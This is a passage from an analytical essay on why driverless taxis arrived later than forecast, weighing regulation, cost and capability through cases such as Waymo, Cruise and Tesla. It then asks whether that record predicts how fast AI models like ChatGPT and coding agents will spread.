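About 60 per cent of respondents named regulation as the main bottleneck in both 2021 and 2023. By 2025 the biggest "pain point" was cost, but that question was about developing the systems, not adopting them. McKinsey does not report whether respondents who blamed regulation gave later dates than those who blamed technology. Unlike the pooled table, that comparison would test the two kinds of reasoning on the same group of people, at the same time and for the same milestone.

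*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 sources and found that those published before 2019 were more optimistic about level 4 and 5 automation than later ones. It also cites an earlier review in which companies and investors were more hopeful than public bodies and researchers. This fits the pooled table, where removing promises made a large difference.

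That earlier review found that no prediction about levels 3 to 5 had come true by September 2022. This seems to conflict with Honda's level 3 car and Waymo's Phoenix service, probably because the review counted only cars that ordinary people can buy. The later, more pessimistic studies were not necessarily better. Like Litman's 2020 revision, they appeared just as driverless services were opening. Forecasters may have been reacting more to missed dates than to the state of the technology.

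The American public, by contrast, became more optimistic. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports a Gallup poll in which 31 per cent of adults in October 2025 expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19 per cent in 2018. The majority who didn't expect this in 2018 were right, though most of them had presumably never studied the technology or the finances of taxi companies.

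### What forecasting crowds expected

Forecasting tournaments ask many people for probabilities and settle each question by fixed rules. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, ran one with nearly 1,600 forecasters. One question was whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. The crowd's estimate started at about 75 per cent in November 2017 and had fallen to 15 per cent by March, when the organisers settled the question as "yes".

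In their recorded reasons, the doubters cited legal liability, consumer mistrust and general uncertainty, while the believers cited Waymo's permit and its trials in Arizona. Both sides used arguments about friction, and the permit turned out to be a better guide to the outcome than the doubters' concerns.

But the organisers' lenient rules counted a programme for selected riders and allowed a safety operator on board, as long as that person was not in the driver's seat. The doubters were right by any ordinary meaning of "open to the public", because Waymo did not open a driverless service to everyone until October 2020.

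Two other questions in the tournament suggest how the crowd went wrong. It gave General Motors a 70 per cent chance of testing a self-driving car in New York by April 2018, largely because the company seemed committed, but the company did not do so. The crowd correctly leaned towards "no" from the start on whether the president would sign a law exempting more driverless cars from safety standards by the end of 2017, reasoning that Congress was busy. People seem to have doubted Congress more readily than they doubted a company's announcement.

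Crowds on Metaculus have erred in both directions. At the end of 2015, zavaindar (2015) asked *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, and 198 forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance to a milestone that did not arrive in time. In Metaculus' *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis* (2021), 13 forecasters had a median of June 2025 for tests in California. WeRide began about ten weeks after the question opened, so the ratio of actual to forecast wait was roughly 0.04. A single regulator can grant a testing permit at any time, so the date is difficult to predict from the industry's general progress.

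More recent crowd forecasts have done well on narrow questions. The median forecast in Metaculus' *in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only ride-hailing service be available* (2024) was 4.1 for the start of 2026, when Waymo's five cities were in four states. In Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025), the crowd's final forecast gave an 83 per cent probability to six or seven by the end of 2025, which was also right because the rules counted San Jose separately from San Francisco. Waymo already had a service by then, so forecasters could extrapolate from the number of places it served and check the result against announced openings.

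However, final probabilities can make a crowd seem better at forecasting than it was. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. The crowd's final forecast was 1 per cent, and the cars were not available by then, but the question stayed open until that day, when people could already see the outcome.

### Other studies of forecasting accuracy

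General research on technology forecasts covers their methods and subjects more than the reasons behind them. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did best at predicting when something would happen, and experts did best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

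Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early. The hopeful forecasts about cars, drones and air taxis were overwhelmingly too early, perhaps because so many were promises by people with something to sell. The study's split between quantitative and expert methods does not match the split between friction and capability, since an engineer forecasting capability can extrapolate error rates and an economist forecasting friction can guess.

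Accuracy also seems to depend on a forecast's subject. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a hundred forecasts from 1967 and judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, but could not explain why. This pattern would have been a poor reason to trust predictions about self-driving cars in 2015.

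Other reviewers disagree about how good long-range forecasts are. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) rates the accuracy of forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 as "respectably high". Luu's 2022 review of well-known futurists, *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, is much harsher and scores Ray Kurzweil, who relies on exponential trends, at 7 per cent. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the record of three science fiction writers "fine", with Isaac Asimov right about half the time, but acknowledges that no clear benchmark separates fine from bad. Luu found that better forecasters had deep, specific knowledge, which could concern cost, such as how Waymo staffed its remote desk, or capability, such as how often its cars failed.

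*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that models based on experience curves, which project how far costs fall as production grows, forecast energy costs better than expert judgement did in a comparison by Meng and colleagues. The paper also describes a later method in which experts judge how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what it will cost. The rate of cost reduction then comes from the history of similar technologies. When researchers checked this method against solar and onshore wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. These results favour records over opinions for estimating costs, but Meng's comparison covered only cost forecasts, so it does not show whether cost is a better guide than capability.

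Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, comes closest to examining the reasoning behind forecasts. He checked the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and found that only four had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies it had not picked had passed that mark. He suggests this was partly because the magazine put too much weight on scientific advances as the source of new products. His finding supports doubts about market forecasts based on laboratory results. But the picks did not predict when a technology would reach a particular milestone, and Funk did not compare them with cost-based forecasts for the same technologies.

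## What actually caused the delays

A forecaster can name the right date for the wrong reason. Someone who predicted in 2013 that regulators would keep driverless taxis off the road until 2020 would have been right about the date, even if the real problem was that the cars weren't ready. To judge the reasoning, we need to find the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle whose removal would have brought deployment forward when removing the others would not. Three tests help:

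- If a place allowed driverless services early and companies came no sooner, permission was not holding them back.
- If an owner covered heavy losses for years and still had no service to offer, the cost of each ride was not holding it back.
- If the rules stayed the same and the service grew as the cars improved, the cars were probably holding it back.

None of these is a controlled experiment. Companies choose easy cities first, and a rich owner can hire better engineers as well as cover losses.

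### Places with different rules

Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving tests in 2015 and by 2018 had set terms for cars with nobody inside. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars across the state and stopped cities from adding their own rules. California was stricter. Its Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may run without a safety driver, and a separate commission decides whether the company may charge for rides, as Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

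| Place | Rules | Driverless service for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Permissive by 2018 | Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 |
| Texas | Permissive from 2017 | Austin, from late 2022 (Cruise) and 2024 (Waymo) |
| California | Separate permits to go driverless and to charge | San Francisco, from 2022 for some riders and June 2024 for anyone |
| China | Permission city by city | Wuhan and other cities, from 2022 |
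| Britain | Permit scheme opened in May 2026 | None yet |

For years, the law allowed more robotaxi service than any company could provide. Texas got its first service about five years after its law passed, at about the same time as California. If permission had been the main obstacle, Texas should have had robotaxis long before California. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 149.5 million driverless miles in California, 92.1 million in Phoenix and only 21.1 million in Austin.

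Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco almost four years after it did so in the Phoenix suburbs, and California's rules probably account for some of that gap. But San Francisco is also much harder to drive in, so a company free to start anywhere would still have picked Phoenix. Waymo estimates that, on the streets its cars use, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

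The case that regulators caused the delay is stronger in Britain, where no company could get a permit for a driverless service before May 2026. But the lack of a permit delays a service only once a company has a car capable of running it. If San Francisco in 2024 was the first good evidence that driverless cars could serve a dense city, British rules can explain about two years of the delay.

China is harder to assess. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo had driven about 170 million by the end of 2025. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Shladover, the engineer who expects level 5 cars in 2075, says censors remove posts about robotaxis that crash or drive badly. In April 2026 Apollo Go's cars stopped all over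 Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the authorities allowed the cars because they were ready or because the authorities were willing to tolerate problems. Still, Arizona and China got driverless services within about two years of each other despite having very different governments. This suggests a common cause, most likely the state of the technology.

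Wing's delivery drone worked in Australia before American rules allowed its widespread use. No robotaxi company in 2017 had a working vehicle held back by regulation in this way. Regulators are also a more direct obstacle for EHang's certified air taxi than they were for self-driving cars in Arizona.

### The same rules with better cars

Arizona's rules have changed little since 2018, so the state offers the best test of what better technology can do. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed a million driverless miles in January 2023, more than two years after it opened its Phoenix service to the public. In the first half of 2026, it drove a million driverless miles in Phoenix alone about every eight days. Waymo's cars improved a great deal in between, but the company also had more money and more cars, so the increase is evidence, but not proof, that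 limited capability caused the delays.

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo was then running cars in the same city with nobody in the front. Texas law did not require the employee, and Tesla could easily have afforded to replace a few damaged cars. Tesla most likely kept someone on board because it did not yet trust the system.

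Tesla's crash record fits this explanation, though less strongly than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, compared with 1.6 for an average driver over the same distance. But robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that most people would never report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, classified only 22 per cent of 736 reported robotaxi crashes as serious enough for a police report. If the same share applies to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes were that serious, which is roughly twice the human rate instead of nearly nine times.

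### What Alphabet's money shows

Google started its car project in 2009 but had no driverless service open to the public until 2020. In the meantime the company, and later its parent Alphabet, paid for engineers, cars and safety drivers while earning almost nothing from passengers. A company willing to do that would have accepted a loss on every ride if the cars had been safe enough to carry passengers without a driver, so high unit cost cannot explain why the first service took so long.

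Cost may explain more about what happened afterwards. A company that loses money on each ride loses more as it grows, and investors were still paying for much of Waymo's expansion in 2026. We can also infer little from Alphabet's patience about companies whose owners wanted a return sooner. GM lost patience with Cruise, which left Waymo without its main American rival.

### How Cruise ended

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Its system had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

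Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees, citing the technical review that Cruise commissioned. According to that review, the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The review found no broken hardware or software. The system could not identify what had happened, although a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout.

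By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company showed officials a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no intent to deceive, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

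The order applied only to California. Cruise voluntarily stopped its cars in the rest of the country, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis. It cited the time and resources needed to grow and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

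Cruise lost its permit first, and GM later gave cost as its reason for ending the robotaxi project. But Cruise would probably have kept the permit if its car had stayed where it stopped. If the company had been frank with the DMV, it might have got the permit back within months, and if GM had been as patient as Alphabet, it might have waited. Any one of these changes could have saved Cruise, so neither regulation nor cost alone explains its failure.

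### California's freeway ban

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software could send them into closed freeway construction zones, as Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports. That autumn three Waymos still drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

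On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near a construction site caused no injuries or collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway driving in California that year.

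For freeways, at least in late 2026, the binding constraint is capability. An order from California's DMV is keeping Waymo off freeways there, but Waymo also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that these were the only places outside California where Waymo had used freeways. Waymo may have been trying to reassure other regulators. Even so, if California lifted its order, the cars would still not recognise a closed road, and fixing that should get the order lifted.

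### When unreliability looks like cost

Companies can make up for some technical failures by paying people to help the machine. Cruise's chief executive said in a comment reprinted by Gizmodo that its cars received remote help for 2 to 4 per cent of their time on the road in 2023. He thought that reducing this further would save little because it was already so low. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. At that ratio, remote help would add 13 to 17 cents to the cost of a paid mile, compared with about 6 cents for Waymo under the same assumptions.

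Waymo's staffing limits how often its cars can request help. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for cars that drove 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant worked. If each request takes one minute and assistants handle requests back to back, the cars can request help at most once every 5.7 miles on average.

Regulation can also determine how much companies spend on remote operators. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress, partly for safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs. At $30 an hour, that ratio would cost 83 cents per paid mile, though Chinese wages are lower and the rule has since loosened. This expense could be classified as a labour cost, a regulatory cost, or a result of limited capability, since better cars might have made the rule unnecessary.

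A forecast based on the cost of remote staff belongs under "mixed", because either a perfect machine or unlimited money would remove the problem.

Spending more money only helps with failures that are slow enough for a person to step in, though. A remote assistant can guide a car that is waiting behind a parked truck. In the San Francisco crash, Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the woman. More assistants could not have prevented that, so a company whose cars make dangerous mistakes in a fraction of a second cannot launch early by spending more.

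### When unreliability looks like regulation

Regulators who doubt a car's safety ask for evidence, and evidence takes time to collect even if the car turns out to be excellent. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how much driving it would take. The earlier rule of about 3*N* error-free miles comes from the same reasoning. Suppose a car causes or suffers a death with probability *F* in any mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *F*, the company needs a run of miles so long that a car with rate *F* would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

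(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 per cent, with the same confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles.

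A regulator who demanded proof from 275 million miles without a death before launch would never get it, because a company needs a large service to drive that far. Neither Arizona nor California demanded it, and Waymo had driven less than half a per cent of that distance when it opened in Phoenix. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take about 4 million injury-free miles. A real fleet will have some injuries and need more miles, but a pilot service could still drive enough.

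The time it takes to make a car safe is a capability delay, and the time it then takes to prove that the car is safe is friction. The two look the same from outside because in both cases a regulator is withholding a permit.

### Has Waymo driven far enough?

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At that spring's pace, they would have passed 275 million within about a week. The calculation that 275 million miles is enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers have assumes that nobody has died.

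At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. In August 2026, after Waymo's count ends, a man in Dallas died after a driver hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

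Nobody has shown that Waymo was to blame for any of these deaths. But the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths that were somebody else's fault, so a fair comparison has to include them for Waymo as well. Each one raises the number of miles needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the human rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time, so the number of deaths is almost no evidence of whether the fleet is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

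The benchmark is also a poor match. It covers every kind of road in the country, while nearly all of Waymo's miles are on city streets. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas here a death counts against Waymo whenever one of its cars was in the crash. The average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If that held for fatal crashes, the comparable human rate would be nearly 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and the miles required after two deaths would fall to about 320 million. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software, and more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistical finding on deaths.

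The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo reports that its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that would be expected from human drivers on the same streets. IIHS independently analysed about 50 million miles up to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Its results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

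### Was capability the main cause?

The best argument that limited capability caused the delays is that the companies already had permission and money. Arizona and Texas had given permission by 2018, Alphabet was willing to lose money for as long as necessary, and GM spent billions on Cruise. Even so, the first service open to the public didn't start until October 2020, and it stayed tiny for more than two years. When regulators did step in, against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026, they were reacting to cars that had done something dangerous.

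The best argument against this view starts in the same Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo had a car by late 2020 that could carry strangers with nobody at the wheel. It still took the company almost six years to reach its tenth city. Recent growth doesn't seem to depend on safer driving either. According to Waymo's figures up to December 2025, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Six months later the reduction was still 82 per cent, although total driverless miles had grown by 59 per cent. Waymo was running more cars in more places, which takes factories, depots, permits and investors.

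Crash rates may leave out much of what a company needs to expand, such as software that can handle an unfamiliar city without months of preparation. Gaps in these capabilities may have contributed to the delays, but Waymo publishes too little to test this. They can't explain everything, because a company with a good enough car still has to build and pay for thousands of copies.

Limited capability was probably the main cause of delay until the first self-driving car services began, which was 2020 in an easy suburb and between 2022 and 2024 in a dense city. Since then, friction has mattered more than capability on ordinary streets, but whether the cars can use freeways still depends on capability.

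This changes how much credit some of the doubters deserve. Brooks was right that no major American city would have driverless taxis with marked stops before 2022. But the obstacles he listed beside that forecast, which were sensor prices, regulation and liability, probably mattered less than the awkward streets and temporary signs he described in an earlier post. His forecast that the taxis would not reach ten cities before 2025 is more likely to have been right for the reasons he gave, because by then companies had working cars and were struggling to expand their fleets.

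## Does the record carry over to forecasts about AI?

Driverless taxis spread slowly even once they worked, because each new city needed cars, depots and permission. Software avoids much of this. OpenAI can offer a new model to the hundreds of millions of people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT, on the day the model comes out. Forecasters disagree about how much of the delay this removes.

### Brooks's four time scales

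In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes roughly 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush often follows, with improvements to the same idea about every six months, and hype grows even faster. He estimates that a finished product takes 20 years or more to reach wide use if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. A technology then needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy.

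One of the argument's two premises is that AI belongs with the technologies on Brooks's list, which run from sailing ships to container shipping. When a reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. But the cycles could be shortening now even if everyone who expected it before was wrong.

The other premise is that Brooks's examples measure how long a working product takes to spread, but several of them don't. He traces self-driving cars back to a talk he heard in 1987 about a car on a freeway near Munich. But cars could not carry the public without a driver until about 2020, so most of those years went into making them work. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives a similar example, a method of robot mapping that he helped invent in 1985. It took 30 years to start becoming practical, after hundreds of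 people had improved it and chips had become cheap.

Linux is a better example of slow adoption. The free operating system appeared in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Some customers can evidently take a long time to adopt a good product even when it is free. But Microsoft sold a rival system, so it was always likely to be one of the last.

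### Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four steps: the invention of new methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by individual people or firms, and the wider changes in organisations and laws that let their use spread. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in organisations and laws.

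Their forecast rests on four premises:

- Tests exaggerate how useful a model is. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards memory, and lawyers spend their days on other things.
- Institutions adopt slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics.
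- Organisations must rearrange their work to benefit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines.
- AI must learn many tasks from real use, and safety limits how fast that use can grow.

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help with patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed.

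Narayanan and Kapoor take the fourth premise from self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Cars also improved with practice, but no company could safely put a million of them on the road to speed up the learning. A company that starts with ten cars and triples the fleet each time it has proved the last version safe needs about ten and a half rounds to reach a million. That takes ten and a half years if each round lasts a year, or ten and a half months if each lasts a month, as it might for software that can do little harm.

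The premise that the consequences of mistakes slow learning fits what happened to robotaxis, but it depends more than the other premises on what the AI is used for. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that booking travel and answering customers are far less dangerous than driving. They think mistakes in those tasks are still serious enough to slow learning, but they don't estimate by how much.

Their argument is also about more than friction, despite its reputation. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says he doesn't expect cost to remain a significant barrier for long. But he has seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make models reliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper in which he, Kapoor and others propose measuring the reliability of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step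 tasks by themselves) separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Reliability is a matter of capability, so their forecast counts as mixed by the tests applied to the transport forecasts.

Their forecast is also hard to score. In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

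### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close.

Karpathy calls what came next a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. In the earlier formula for self-driving cars, τ, the time for each tenfold cut in errors, therefore stays constant. Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, so τ was roughly 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, a system that works 90 per cent of the time would take another 7 to 10 years to reach 99.999 per cent.

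This applies to AI agents only if they need a very low error rate to be useful. Karpathy thinks they do in professional software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not in casual programming. Long tasks also require each step to be more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. Real agents can do better because they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

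The comparison also assumes that each nine takes an AI company as long as it took Tesla, and there is some evidence against this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that the length of task they can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a model is equally likely to fail in any minute of work, doubling the length of task it can complete means halving its error rate. Each nine is a tenfold cut in errors, which takes 3.3 halvings, or about 13 months at the current pace. At the earlier pace it took about 23 months, which is close to Tesla's time. So agents may gain nines in the same way as cars, but nearly twice as fast. METR's measure is less informative about work where success is harder to judge.

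### Why software might be different

One of Patel's objections to Karpathy in the same interview was that serving one more customer with an AI model costs very little, while Waymo has to buy another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Companies do have to build data centres, but the same chips can serve a lawyer in the morning and a programmer in the afternoon.

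Patel also suggested that language models already have the general understanding that took car developers years to build. Giving a model a new kind of job would then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, "which is hard but not like a 10-year-long task". Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well. Waymo took almost six years to get from its first city to its tenth, which suggests that even expanding to new cities can be slow. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice-president says that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. He isn't neutral, because Waymo's head start would be worth much less if he were wrong.

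Another difference is how much harm a mistake can do. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that a car can kill someone when it makes a mistake, whereas a language model may produce nonsense. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph and a programmer can restore yesterday's code, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Some software mistakes are permanent, as in Karpathy's example of leaked data.

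Many uses of AI also need nobody's permission. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, even though the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

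Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys covered different questions, so both can be right. They show that doctors took up AI quickly without waiting for their hospitals, but that few used it in 2024 for the decisions that matter most.

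The history of robotaxis supports the AI Futures Project on when a service starts, because Waymo needed only one willing state, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly other states follow. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, describes how aggressive adopters might still win by taking customers from cautious competitors, as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws. Uber could do this because its drivers already had cars. Companies that adopt AI are in a similar position, since their staff already have computers.

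The AI Futures Project's most important argument is that the laboratories building AI can use a new model the day it works, without needing a licence, a sales team or willing customers. If the model speeds up their research, they get a better model sooner and can use that one too. On this view, slow adoption in hospitals and banks barely matters, because the decisive adoption happens inside a few companies. Robotaxi companies had nothing comparable, because a car that drives well does not help engineers design the next one.

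Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this avoids the external limits, because a better design still needs products, permits and experience of real use. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference, arguing that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI doesn't belong in the same class as earlier technologies. A reply to Karpathy, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, adds that diffusion delays the outcome by some years without changing it. That is a fair point about the outcome, but it doesn't help someone who has to forecast the year.

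### A billion users, and what they do

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late September 2026, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If this counts as deployment at scale, it took 3.8 years, compared with 20 years for software under Brooks's rule, a delay ratio of 0.19. That is one of the largest pessimistic errors in this record, though Brooks gave a rule of thumb, not a dated forecast about chatbots.

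Even so, ChatGPT grew more slowly than OpenAI expected. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* (Palazzolo and Woo, 2026) reported in July that the chatbot was only then approaching its goal. If OpenAI set that target a year ahead, the ratio is about 1.6, the same as for Sergey Brin's 2012 forecast about self-driving cars. Companies seem to set dates that are too early for their own products, even for products that spread faster than almost any before them.

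Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the number of users is the wrong measure. They distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

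That last figure also shows how quickly friction in software can disappear. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, chose automatically when to reason at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. OpenAI brought this about by changing a default, without users changing their habits, whereas a robotaxi company can't open a depot by changing a software setting.

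Heavier uses are growing from a much smaller base. By the end of September 2026, 35 million people a week used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, or ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3 per cent of OpenAI's users. Earlier in the year OpenAI had put Codex alone at just over 2 million, so growth has been very fast, even allowing for the second product. The number of businesses using OpenAI's products rose to 2.5 million, from the two million CTV News reported in the summer. But a business counts once whether it has one user or ten thousand, so the increase is weak evidence of how much of their work has changed.

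A survey of researchers allows a closer comparison. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots for research by early 2026, but only 20 per cent had adopted agents that write and run the code for an analysis. Most had not adopted them even though the agents require no licence or new hardware and a bad analysis is easy to redo. Still, 20 per cent is a lot for tools that were about a year old, and this adoption is much faster than a 20-year wait.

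More than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, involved delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people still typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

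### Inside an AI company

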